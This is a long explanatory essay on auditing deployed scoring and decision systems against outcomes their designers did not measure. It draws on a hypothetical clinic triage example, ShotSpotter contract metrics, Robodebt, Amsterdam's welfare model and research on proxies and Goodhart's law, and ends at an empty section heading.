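# Auditing deployed decision systems against outcomes their designers chose not to measure

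## What it means to audit a system against an omitted outcome

Hospitals, courts, schools and welfare offices use software to score and rank people. They usually judge these systems by the quantity the software predicts, or by a figure the organisation has to raise or lower. An audit against an omitted outcome judges a system by a result that matters to the people affected but that nobody included in its design or evaluation. The audit takes place after deployment, when the system has begun to change what happens to people.

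Results so far give some reason to audit deployed decision systems for outcomes their designers did not measure. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, call the evidence that these systems improve social outcomes slim or inconsistent. The Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning tool, reportedly scored above 0.80 on a standard measure of accuracy, but it missed 67% of patients with sepsis in an external test. Some schools that use software to predict which students will drop out have documented higher graduation rates, while others have found little or no effect.

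### The basic terms

Suppose a clinic has 2,000 patients with long-term illnesses and enough nurses to give 200 of them extra care at home. It buys software that scores and ranks every patient. This is a **deployed decision system**, meaning software in live use that scores, ranks, flags or decides cases, either alone or to advise a person.

The system's **target**, also called its label, is the recorded quantity that its developers trained it to predict or tuned it to raise. Here the target is whether a patient will have an emergency admission to the local hospital within twelve months. The clinic wants fewer admissions, but it mainly wants to find the patients who most need care. Health need is a **construct**, the thing people care about and want a recorded quantity to stand for. Charts don't record need, so the clinic uses admissions as a **proxy**, a recorded quantity that stands in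 for a construct nobody observes directly.

Replacing an outcome with a measurable stand-in always requires assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many of the harms people blame on algorithms start when a designer treats the stand-in as the same thing as the construct it is meant to measure. One of their examples is COMPAS, a risk score used by American courts, whose documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. That definition omits crimes that lead to no arrest and counts false arrests as reoffending. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, suggest deciding what you would ask an oracle who knew the future, then comparing that with the outcomes in your data. For example, a clinic might want to ask which patients will lose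 their independence unless a nurse visits, when its data record who went to hospital.

Over the year, some patients will go into serious decline, meaning that they become unable to wash, dress or eat without help. Serious decline is an **omitted outcome** because it matters a great deal to patients and the people who look after them, but the developers did not train the software on it and the clinic's annual review leaves it out. The annual review is an **own-objective evaluation**, which judges a system by its target or by the measure its operator earns rewards for.

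To measure serious decline, an auditor needs an **independent outcome measure**, whose records come from neither the system nor the decisions it drives. Home assessments of all the patients, by people who do not know the scores, would qualify. The nurses' visit notes would be unsuitable because nurses visit the patients whom the software ranks highly, so the notes would show decline only in those patients.

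### Three questions about the clinic

Suppose the clinic splits its patients at random into two lists of 1,000, with 100 places for extra care on each. On one list, the nurses choose who gets a place, as they always have, and on the other, the places go to the 100 patients with the highest scores. We treat the numbers below as exact, although in a real year, with lists this small, a gap of fifteen patients could easily be luck.

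To check whether the system predicts its target, the clinic runs the software on a list of 1,000 patients from the year before, when nurses made all the choices. Of the 100 patients with the highest scores, 40 (40%) had an emergency admission, compared with 90 (10%) of the other 900, so the score does predict emergency admissions.

*Does using the system change the target?* Using the software lowered emergency admissions. After a year, 115 patients on the list it ranked had been admitted, compared with 130 on the nurses' list.

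*Does using the system affect the outcome people care about?* The home assessments find 75 cases of serious decline among people on the software's list and 60 among people on the nurses' list.

| Patients per 1,000 | Nurses choose | Software ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency admission | 130 | 115 |
| Serious decline | 60 | 75 |

A small shift in who gets a nurse is enough to produce this. The nurses had given 50 of their places to people who often end up in hospital and 50 to housebound people who were very ill but seldom reached a hospital. The software keeps the frequent users and replaces the housebound patients with 50 more frequent users. Extra care cuts the new patients' chance of admission from 50% to 20%, so 15 fewer are admitted. Losing care raises the housebound patients' chance of serious decline from 20% to 50%, so 15 more decline seriously. If the clinic evaluated the system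 against its own objective, it would correctly find that the system is accurate and lowers admissions.

Raji and colleagues write *Z* for the policy change a system brings and *Y* for the outcome. The effect on the clinic's target is the average of *Y* with the system minus its average without it, or 0.115 − 0.130 = −0.015. For serious decline, say *W*, the same subtraction gives 0.075 − 0.060 = +0.015. A clinic that never records *W* cannot calculate this second effect.

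An accurate model does not guarantee an improvement in the outcome it predicts. Raji and colleagues point out that a prediction can affect an outcome only through somebody's decision; telling a doctor that a patient's risk is 80% does not treat the patient. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical case in which a model stays accurate while patients do worse. A hospital wants to cut back on radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer, so it builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth. It then gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the longest predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients it would have helped. They die sooner, as the model predicted,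 and the model separates short survivors from long ones at least as well as before.

A score can also look less accurate because the care it prompts prevents the outcome it predicts. In the clinic, 40 of the 100 top-ranked patients had an admission before the software was in use. Only 25 do now, because 50 of them get nurses' visits they used to go without.

### Why designers leave outcomes out

Often no record of the outcome exists. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes how designers use proxies instead. Employers want to know who would succeed in a job, but success is subjective, so evaluations use past hiring decisions. Welfare agencies want to find fraud, but fraud depends on intent, so the UK's Department for Work and Pensions used whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, which includes honest mistakes. Starting with the data on file is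 reasonable, and sometimes it is the only option. It is harder to justify never looking further, because testing a system against the same proxy can miss the flaw entirely, as Coston also points out. After launch, the clinic could pay for home assessments of a few hundred patients.

Other outcomes take years to appear. If the clinic cared about kidney failure a decade from now, it could hardly wait ten years before choosing whom to visit, and a model trained on decade-old cases would reflect decade-old medicine. I think leaving such an outcome out of the design is clearly defensible, provided someone is responsible for returning to it later.

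Sometimes people disagree about what the construct is. "Need" could mean the risk of dying, the amount of pain, or how much a nurse's visit would help, and each definition picks out different patients. Raji and colleagues describe one version of this dispute, over whether a service should rank people by how badly they would fare without help or by how much better they would fare with it. Ranking by how badly people would fare protects the worst-off, while ranking by improvement can achieve more in total when places are limited. A designer has to choose a definition, which is reasonable if the designer states it. Jacobs and Wallach want people to argue such questions openly as disagreements about values, rather than hide them in the mathematics.

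An outcome may also be another agency's responsibility. When a housebound patient declines, the burden falls on the family and on the council's home-care budget, and the clinic may never hear of it. Privacy law and incompatible records can make such outcomes hard for a designer to measure, but they are a much weaker reason for a public body not to evaluate them, since both agencies serve the same person. Raji and colleagues expect that thorough evaluations may require organisations to merge records. They note that New York City publishes extensive material on the accuracy of its pretrial risk tool, but not on how judges' release decisions change with the score.

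Finally, the people who run or sell a system may not want the omitted outcome measured. A manager whose bonus depends on admissions has little to gain from a survey of decline, and a vendor has even less. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes a system that saves an office money by shifting delay, paperwork and appeals onto applicants. An operator who suspects that this is happening has no good excuse for not checking.

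Most omissions don't require bad intent. Ragnedda and Ruiu say that designing a care-management algorithm to predict cost could seem administratively sensible because cost data were available. Designers with several aims also tend to encode the one they can measure. Coston and colleagues call the result omitted payoff bias, meaning that the system does worse on the combined aims than a test on the single aim had suggested.

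### Goodhart's law

Using a proxy to steer decisions can also weaken the proxy. Charles Goodhart made this point about monetary policy in 1975, and it was later reworded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that the damage varies. The paper treats the measure *M* as the goal *G* plus a discrepancy *ξ*, and examines how *G* changes as *M* increases. If both parts follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, *G* keeps rising, even though its correlation with *M* fades at the top. If the discrepancy produces extreme values far more often than the goal does, a very high *M* mostly reflects a very high discrepancy. In one example, where large discrepancies go with low values of the goal, pushing *M* up drives *G* towards its minimum. The patients at the top of the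 clinic's ranking may therefore be the sickest, or they may live next door to the hospital, and the admissions data alone cannot show which.

### How this differs from other checks

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of a specific system against stated expectations, for the purpose of accountability. Independent means that the assessors work separately from the engineers, even if both work for the same company. This definition covers several quite different exercises.

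The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* describes a bias audit as a narrow test of one hypothesis, such as whether a system treats people differently by race or gender. The clinic's software could pass such an audit by predicting admissions equally well for men and women, and still take nurses away from housebound patients. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) gives a hiring example in which a company predicts performance reviews from applicants' CVs and checks for equal treatment only against those reviews. If the reviews are biased, the model can pass and carry the bias forward. A bias audit that compared groups on an independent outcome measure would avoid this problem, and would also be an audit against an omitted outcome.

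A compliance check compares a system with laws, regulations or agreed terms. The clinic might have lawful data, full documentation and a named person in charge, yet be subject to no rule that mentions serious decline. Ragnedda and Ruiu worry that an audit that starts after the institution has picked its objective can end up certifying that objective.

A drift monitor detects **drift**, a change over time in a system's inputs, its accuracy or the relation between the two. In the clinic, it would raise an alarm when admissions among top-ranked patients fell from 40 to 25, even though that fall is an improvement, and raise none about housebound patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues object to accuracy as the leading measure because it can lead an operator to keep a harmful policy or withdraw a helpful one.

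An audit against an omitted outcome is a type of what the Ada Lovelace Institute calls algorithmic impact evaluation, which studies a system's effects on a population once it is in use. In this type, the auditor looks for effects that the operator does not track.

### Where the methods come from

**Health technology assessment** (HTA) is the structured review by which health systems decide whether a drug, device or program is worth using and paying for. *HTA Metro Map* quotes an established definition that covers a technology's "indirect and unintended consequences" as well as its intended effects. Assessors therefore have long experience weighing clinical results alongside costs, patients' preferences and ethical concerns.

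**Public-sector performance audit** examines whether a government program is economical, efficient and effective. INTOSAI, the international body for national audit offices, sets the standard in *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), under which the auditor normally selects the criteria and does the measuring. The auditor can therefore measure serious decline even if the clinic never has.

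**Model monitoring** is the routine measurement of a system in use, which supplies the logs and repeated checks that a one-off study lacks. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, describes the best practices and even the vocabulary of monitoring as nascent. The report covers only the system and the components it directly interacts with, and excludes broader societal indicators.

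## Establishing what the system was built to achieve and how its success was judged

Before looking for outcomes that an evaluation left out, an auditor has to know what it included. This means writing down the operator's publicly stated goal, the system's target, the measure the operator reports as success, and whatever earns the operator or the vendor money or praise. These are usually in different documents, and often nobody has compared them.

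| | Where to look | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Public goal | Council minutes, tenders, policy orders, press releases | Extra care for the patients who most need it |
| Target | Methodology reports, technical manuals, algorithm registers | An emergency admission within twelve months |
| Reported success | Evaluation reports, annual reviews, sales material | Fewer emergency admissions |
| Money or praise | Contracts, service agreements, bonus schemes | A manager's bonus for fewer admissions |

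Government bodies describe the algorithms they use in public lists called algorithm registers. These and other documents leave things out, so the auditor should also interview the person who bought the system, a developer and someone who acts on its output, and ask each of them what result would make them stop using it. It helps to record who stated each goal and when, because people sometimes revise a goal after seeing the results.

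For the clinic, the last three rows all concern admissions, so the vendor, the manager and the annual review agree. Only the public goal gives a reason to check further.

If the target differs from the public goal, as inaccurate claims differ from benefit fraud, somebody chose a proxy, and the auditor needs to test how closely it follows the goal. If the reported measure differs from the target, the system may be getting credit for something it didn't cause. Admissions, for example, could fall in a mild winter while the software's predictions got worse. And if payment depends only on the reported measure, the vendor loses nothing when the system falls short of the public goal. These gaps are good reasons to measure something the operator has not, though they don't prove that the system does harm.

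### Gunshot detection

Many American cities pay for microphones that detect gunfire. The best-known system is ShotSpotter, made by SoundThinking. When a loud noise reaches several microphones, software classifies it and works out where it came from. A SoundThinking employee then listens to the recording, normally within a minute, and decides whether to alert the police.

ShotSpotter's publicly stated goal varies by source. In Chicago, a 2017 police order made it part of the department's strategy for reducing gang violence, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). In the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, the city's police say that it gets officers to a more accurate location sooner than a 911 call does, which helps victims and protects the officers.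 SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* (2026) describes the "core purpose" as detecting gunfire that nobody reports and getting police and first responders there faster. A system could achieve some of these goals and not others, so the auditor should record all of them.

The software is meant to determine whether a noise was gunfire. An auditor would want to know who labeled its training recordings, since a listener's opinion is weaker evidence than a shell casing found on the pavement.

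The company answered the Chicago report by saying that its system was 97% accurate, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Questions Raised About Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection*. Its income comes from subscriptions. Chicago signed a three-year contract for $33 million, and New York had paid $45.4 million by June 2023. When New York renewed in 2021, it added a requirement that the company detect at least 90% of outdoor gunfire in the covered areas and locate it to within 25 metres. If the company misses this target in a borough in at least two months of a quarter, it owes the police a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees.

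### How New York counts to 90%

An accuracy percentage means little without the counting rule. New York's contract has one:

performance = published incidents ÷ (published incidents + missed incidents + false negatives)

A published incident is any alert the company sends to the police. A missed incident is a confirmed outdoor shooting that the sensors did not pick up. A false negative is a shooting that the sensors picked up but the software or the reviewer dismissed.

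False alarms raise this score, because each one adds to both the top and the bottom of the fraction. In Manhattan in January 2022, the company sent 102 alerts, missed 18 shootings and dismissed 2 more, which gives 102 ÷ 122, or 84%. If it had sent another 78 alerts, all for fireworks, the score would have been 180 ÷ 200, or 90%, and it would have met the standard. The rule matters even if the company never does this on purpose, because a reviewer with a minute to decide has no contractual reason to hold back a doubtful alert.

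The formula also counts a missed shooting only if the police learn of it, either because someone calls 911 or because a patrol comes across it. If the sensors miss a shot and nobody reports it, the calculation leaves it out, even though SoundThinking says its product is meant to detect unreported gunfire.

From January to June 2023, the score was above 90% in every borough. Over the same months, officers who answered the alerts confirmed a shooting 8% to 13% of the time.

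### What auditors and researchers measured instead

The New York City Comptroller's staff examined what officers found when they arrived. In June 2023, police responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 (13%) as shootings, found that 47 were something else, such as firecrackers, and could not confirm the other 771. Police units spent about 427 hours on the alerts they did not confirm.

The police reasonably objected that evidence may turn up later and that their records would not show it. A shot into the air may also leave nothing to find, so on these figures the share of alerts that were real gunfire could be anywhere from 13% to 95%. This makes confirmed shootings a poor measure of the software's accuracy, although they show how often an alert gives officers something to investigate. The auditors also found that 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings had no matching 911 call. This is the best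 evidence in the audit that the system does what its maker intends, but the contractual score does not include it.

Chicago's older figures are similar. The Chicago Office of Inspector General counted 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021, of which 4,556 led to evidence of a gun crime. That is 9.1% of all alerts, or 10.9% of the 41,830 for which the police had recorded an outcome. These rates could be consistent with the company's 97% if the company counted roughly as New York does. PBS's *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system* reports that the office also complained that police record-keeping hindered a proper analysis.

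The evidence for faster response is better. In June 2023, New York's officers took an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds to reach the scene of an alert and 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about shots outdoors. Public data had suggested a gap of about five minutes, but that figure compared alerts with all critical 911 calls, including burglaries. The gap of 1 minute 38 seconds is also uncertain, because both times are measured from when the police receive the message. The company takes 43 seconds on average to send an alert, while a witness may wait several minutes before calling.

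SoundThinking lists other studies that found faster police response. In Camden, New Jersey, police reached gunshot victims in 3.7 minutes with an alert and 5.4 without one, and in Durham, North Carolina, the median response time fell by 1.2 minutes. A vendor's list is bound to be selective, but this one includes mixed results from Milwaukee, and the Comptroller, who advised against renewing the contract without a fuller evaluation, also found faster response.

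Response time is only a surrogate outcome, an early or indirect result that stands in for a final one. Residents presumably want a quicker response because it might help catch more offenders, prevent shootings or save victims' lives.

The results on catching offenders are disappointing. Police in Kansas City were no more likely to solve a shooting inside the sensors' range than a comparable one outside it. The sensors also don't seem to prevent many shootings. They had no measurable effect on fatal or non-fatal shootings in Chicago between 2012 and 2019, though officers recovered more guns. In St Louis, police responses to reported gunfire rose by 80% with no significant fall in crime, according to research summarised by the Inspector General. SoundThinking can point to Winston-Salem, North Carolina, where aggravated assaults and homicides fell by 24% in the covered area, but that result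 is unusual. *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (Buchanan, 2026) quotes a 2026 review which concluded that the technology "has not resulted in consistent crime reduction".

The most favourable finding is that a smaller share of shooting victims died where ShotSpotter was in use. The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Researchers* (2024), an opinion article in the Chicago Tribune, presented an analysis of shootings close to the boundaries between police districts with and without the system. Streets on either side of a boundary tend to be alike in other ways, so a difference in deaths is more likely to come from the system. According to an editorial in the Star Tribune, the fatality rate was about 4 percentage points lower with the technology; the overall rate was 17%. Across the 2,124 shootings in the covered areas in 2023, that would come to about 85 lives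 saved in a year.

By SoundThinking's account, the researchers put the chance of a benefit like this at roughly three in four, which is encouraging but leaves considerable doubt. In Kansas City, the sensors did not change the share of shooting victims who died. Chicago never used the alerts to dispatch paramedics, according to WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026), so any lives saved probably depended on police officers arriving first. Even so, an audit that examined only evidence found at the scene would have missed the strongest argument for keeping the system.

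### What the cities did next

Chicago switched off ShotSpotter, its gunshot detection system, in September 2024. Rob Vargas, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, then compared the months before and after. According to WTTW News, he found that in the areas that had lost the sensors, police answered the most urgent 911 calls, excluding gunshots, four minutes faster, and homicides fell by more than 32%. SoundThinking, the company behind ShotSpotter, replied that he had compared summer with winter, and that response times had also improved by two minutes in places that never had the system. The company has the stronger argument. Homicides fell by 30% across the whole city in 2025, according to the University of Chicago Crime Lab (2025), so it would be a mistake to credit the removal for the decline. However, the wave of violence some people had predicted did not arrive.

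Many Chicago aldermen still want a replacement for ShotSpotter. In November 2026 the council gave the city's procurement chief 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*). The city's tender lists faster first aid among its aims, but its performance requirements are 95% accuracy and an alert within 60 seconds. Chicago could repeat New York's problem unless the contract's definition of accuracy counts false alarms against the vendor.

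Detroit's council voted five to four in June 2026 to renew its ShotSpotter contract at a cost of $2.1 million, according to WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (2026). In December, Phoenix approved up to $6.1 million over five years for a rival system called FireFLY. Buchanan reports that the police department's internal evaluation found a fall in response times from 18 minutes to 12. Crime had also fallen in the same areas, but a police commander conceded that too many other things had changed to credit the sensors. Phoenix therefore has a result for response time, the measure its police chose, but little evidence about whether the system makes anyone safer.

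### How often operators check only their own objective

Many public bodies know less about whether their systems are succeeding than Phoenix did. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* reports a 2024 survey of 70 government organisations, which were using, were testing or had abandoned a total of 433 AI systems. The organisations did not know whether 42 of the 120 systems in use (35%) were meeting expectations, sometimes because nobody had set goals beforehand. An auditor of such a system would have to leave the "reported success" row blank, and that absence is itself worth reporting.

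Even where the Dutch organisations had an answer, it concerned only what they themselves had expected. Auditors also cannot rely on registers, because only 5% of the systems in the survey were in the government's Algorithm Register.

EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), a joint project of twelve national audit institutions, found that governments did not consistently evaluate their AI projects. Performance indicators often focused on efficiency, with less attention to the quality of the service or its risks. This focus is understandable because many of these projects exist to save staff time. But if an office processed applications faster while making more mistakes, an efficiency indicator would show only the gain in speed.

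Even in medicine, which has long measured what happens to patients, publications on AI often omit important measures. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* (Xu, Veillard and Kong, 2026) examined 275 publications on AI in health care. Only 13 (4.7%) recorded measures of workflow or process, 20 (7.3%) compared results between groups of patients, and 4 (1.5%) contained a formal economic evaluation. The selection favoured publications that mentioned prospective tests, deployment or costs, so these percentages might be lower in a random sample.

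These figures describe publications of several kinds, including reviews. They don't count endpoints, the outcomes that clinical trials set out to measure, so they can't show how many trials looked at survival or quality of life. Evidence from systems in use is even scarcer. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found only 18 studies that met its criteria for research on clinical AI after development, and some of those did not involve a live system.

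### Two ways to get this step wrong

One mistake is to accept the vendor's definitions. "Published incidents" are noises that the company's own reviewers believed to be shootings, though the term sounds like a count of actual shootings. An auditor who checked only the arithmetic and the 90% standard would have found the New York contract largely satisfactory. The stated goal can also change. SoundThinking's "core purpose" of 2026 leaves out the reduction in gang violence that Chicago's police had in mind in 2017. An auditor should hold the public body to the reasons it gave for spending the money, even though the company is entitled to say what its product can do.

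An audit can wrongly fault a system for missing a goal that nobody adopted. The Illinois Criminal Justice Information Authority's *Police Technology* cites reporters in San Francisco who found that more than 3,000 gunfire alerts had led to a single arrest for a gun offence. The system's vendor says it aims to tell police about unreported gunfire, not to increase arrests. According to Smart Cities Dive, the vendor similarly complained that the New York audit focused on the wrong metrics.

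The complaint is fair if an auditor treats arrests as a promise the city broke. It is much weaker if the auditor says openly that arrests are an additional outcome and explains why residents might care about them. The City of Minneapolis' *Landscape of Municipal Analysis on Gunshot Detection Systems* includes another good example, which is whether the sensors change how readily residents call 911. In St Louis, calls reporting gunfire fell by about 30% after the sensors were installed.

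## Finding the outcomes that were left out

An auditor could read all of ShotSpotter's contract without thinking to check how readily residents call 911. Auditors have to look beyond the operator's own documents to find outcomes like this. They are worth finding because when an organisation works hard to improve one outcome, others that need the same staff or money often get worse.

### Why neglected outcomes can get worse

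Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who values *L* things and a machine whose objective includes only *J* of them (*J* < *L*). They assume that the person is better off with more of each thing, that each thing uses up some of a limited resource, and that the machine keeps increasing its objective for as long as it can. The machine therefore keeps moving resources from the things its objective omits to the things it includes, until the omitted things are as low as they can go.

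Suppose a benefits office has 100 caseworker hours a week, and software splits them between checking claims for fraud and helping people whose paperwork is incomplete. The first few hours on either task do the most good, so let *h* hours on a task be worth 10√*h*. The software's objective counts only the value of the fraud checks.

| Hours checking | Hours helping | Value of checks | Value of help | Total |
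|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 45 | 89 | 134 |
| 50 | 50 | 71 | 71 | 141 |
| 80 | 20 | 89 | 45 | 134 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Increasing checks from 20 hours to 50 raises the objective and benefits the office. Beyond 50 hours, the objective keeps rising while the total falls, until nobody gets any help. An evaluation that measured only fraud would show improvement at every step.

In this example the total never drops below 100, but *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) also gives conditions under which overall value can fall without limit. Roughly, the harm from running down the neglected things has to keep growing without limit, as it would if each task were worth the logarithm of its hours. That is a strong assumption about a benefits office. The review from NeurIPS, which published the paper, similarly lists the applicability of the results to current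 real-world settings as a concern.

Pay can do the same thing to people. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a worker who divides attention between several tasks and for whom the cost of effort depends only on the total. In a simple version with two tasks, the worker picks efforts *t*₁ and *t*₂ to maximise

*a*₁*t*₁ + *a*₂*t*₂ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the rates of pay for each task and *C* is the cost of the effort. An hour costs the worker the same wherever it goes, so every hour goes to the better-paid task. If nobody can measure the second task, *a*₂ is zero, and any bonus for the first draws attention away from the second.

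Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be better than a bonus even when one task is easy to measure. Their example is teachers' pay. Critics of bonuses for test scores feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to teach the basic skills on the test. A caseworker appraised on frauds detected has a similar reason to hurry through a call from someone who can't find a payslip.

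Neither argument applies when the outcomes don't compete. If the office uses new money to hire separate staff for fraud checks, the help it gives claimants need not suffer. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend separating tasks for this reason. An employer who can monitor the quality of the other work also runs less risk that staff will neglect it. Some outcomes improve together. For example, a clearer form reduces honest mistakes and speeds up payment.

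Other harms do not come from competition for staff time. If software holds a payment until somebody has checked it, the system's design causes the delay, and more staff would shorten it without removing it. An auditor can therefore use the theory to ask a useful question about what staff would otherwise have done with their time, but that question will not uncover every outcome that matters.

### How to search

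In 1972 the philosopher Michael Scriven proposed goal-free evaluation, in which the evaluator doesn't know what a program is for. At the clinic whose software ranks patients by their risk of an emergency admission, an evaluator who knows this will ask about admissions, while a goal-free evaluator will ask patients and nurses what has changed since last year. The goal-free evaluator might learn from a patient's daughter that the nurse stopped coming in the spring. The evaluator records every effect people report, good or bad, and only then compares the list with the clinic's objective.

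This partly conflicts with the advice to reconstruct the objective first. The easiest solution is for two people to split the work, with the interviewer not reading the documents until the interviews are over.

*What, How, and Why?*, a comparison of 12 goal-free evaluations, found that the evaluators typically interviewed people they had not chosen at random. They used goal-free evaluation to supplement goal-based evaluation, partly to find side effects. Such interviews can show that nurses stopped visiting someone, but not how often this happened.

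A second method starts from the operator's theory of how the system helps and works out how the same steps could do harm. Bonell, Jamal and colleagues (2015), in *'Dark logic'*, propose it for public health programs. They were partly responding to an English youth-work program that was meant to reduce teenage pregnancy and appeared to increase it. For the clinic, the work might go like this:

1. Draw the chain of events the operator expects. The software ranks patients, nurses visit those at the top, and fewer of them go into hospital.
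2. At each link, ask who could lose. A nurse who visits one patient has less time for another.
3. Look at similar programs elsewhere and find out what went wrong with them.
4. Take the draft to people who do the work or live with the results. A nurse might point out that patients could learn to call an ambulance in order to move up the list.
5. Follow each harmful chain as far as something countable, such as the number of housebound patients who can no longer wash without help.

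Dark logic works best for harms that somebody can imagine in advance. It also tends to produce a list of more possible harms than any audit could measure, and some will be far-fetched.

Auditors can easily forget people whom the system never scores. In *Near-Term Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Matrix*, O'Neil and Gunn (2020) suggest a grid with a row for each group with a stake in an algorithm and a column for each kind of concern. The clinic's rows would include family carers and the council's home-care team, and its columns might be health, money, time and the chance to correct a mistake. Most cells will turn up nothing useful, but the cell for family carers and money could lead auditors to an outcome nobody had mentioned, such as a daughter giving up her job.

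Health technology assessment offers a ready-made list of headings. The Core Model of EUnetHTA, a network of European assessment agencies, has nine domains: the health problem and its current treatment, the technology's technical characteristics, safety, clinical effectiveness, costs, ethics, organisational aspects, patient and social aspects, and law. The clinic's annual review covers part of clinical effectiveness and perhaps some costs. An auditor might ask, under organisational aspects, how far nurses now travel between visits. The list suits public decisions less well because it has no separate heading for wrong decisions and how to correct them.

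In medicine, researchers have agreed on core outcome sets, short lists of outcomes that every trial in a field should at least measure. Patients can change these lists substantially. In 2002, people with rheumatoid arthritis joined the meetings of OMERACT, a group that sets standards for rheumatology trials, and pointed to fatigue, which the existing core set left out. OMERACT later recommended measuring it. An auditor in a field without such a set can borrow the procedure by collecting candidate outcomes from earlier studies and interviews, asking the people affected and the staff to rate them separately, showing each group the other's ratings, and letting both rate again.

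Complaints and appeals are usually the easiest place to look, because the operator already has them. One complaint is enough to put an outcome on the list. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a woman with a history of suicidal thoughts whose benefit claim the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) repeatedly reviewed. Her account gives an auditor a reason to examine repeat reviews and claimants' mental health, which would not come up in a discussion of savings, though it cannot show how many others had the same experience.

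The number of complaints is much less useful than their content. People complain when they know that a decision was wrong, know whom to tell and have the energy to do it. A system that mostly harms people who are ill or speak little English may generate very few complaints.

These searches produce overlapping lists, and an auditor can reasonably stop when several interviews in a row add no outcomes. Choosing which outcomes to measure is a separate task.

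### Effects on the people who use the system

A system can also change the staff who work with it, and an evaluation that always leaves the software switched on won't show this. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on screen during a bowel examination. After its introduction, the doctors used the software for some examinations but not others.

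The researchers measured how often 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in examinations done without the software. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. This drop of 6 percentage points is too large to put down to chance alone.

It is less certain that the software caused the decline. The doctors also became busier, with 1,382 examinations in the later period counting aided ones, and tired doctors may miss more. Even with the software on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower share than before it was introduced. This suggests that something else had changed too, perhaps the workload or the mix of patients. The study is still a good reason to test unaided skill, especially in a hospital whose software might fail or whose doctors also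 work elsewhere.

In the same way, if the clinic's nurses stop choosing patients themselves, they may become worse at noticing when a housebound patient's health is declining.

### Two benefit systems that went wrong

Systems that look for benefit fraud or overpayment are a good subject for these methods, because operators tend to judge them by money saved and the people they affect have little money. The best-known failure is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used no machine learning. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared people's annual income in tax records with the fortnightly income they had reported while on benefits. Where the two did not match, it often spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights and demanded repayment of any apparent overpayment.

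Somebody might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lose the job, and claim benefits for the second half while truthfully reporting no income. Averaged over the whole year, their income is A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would treat this person as having hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, unless they could produce payslips to prove otherwise.

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, if a person could not find their payslips or did not open the government's letter, the false debt stood and looked like money saved. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

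Appeals had given early warning. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare cases ruled that an average does not prove what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. The department did not appeal, the rulings stayed unpublished, and the scheme continued for more than two years. An auditor reviewing appeals should therefore ask for unpublished decisions, including those the operator lost and did not contest.

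Amsterdam took far more care with Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes how the city tested the model for bias and found that it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. Engineers adjusted the training data to correct this, but in a live pilot in 2023 the model was biased against Dutch applicants and women instead. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers did without being any better at finding real problems, so the city dropped it.

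The pilot served its purpose because the city had decided to count wrongful flags and acted on what it found. But an advisory council that included people on benefits had opposed the project even after the work on bias. Its members did not want software to treat applicants as suspects, and comparing error rates between groups could not have addressed that objection.

### The Universal Credit advances model

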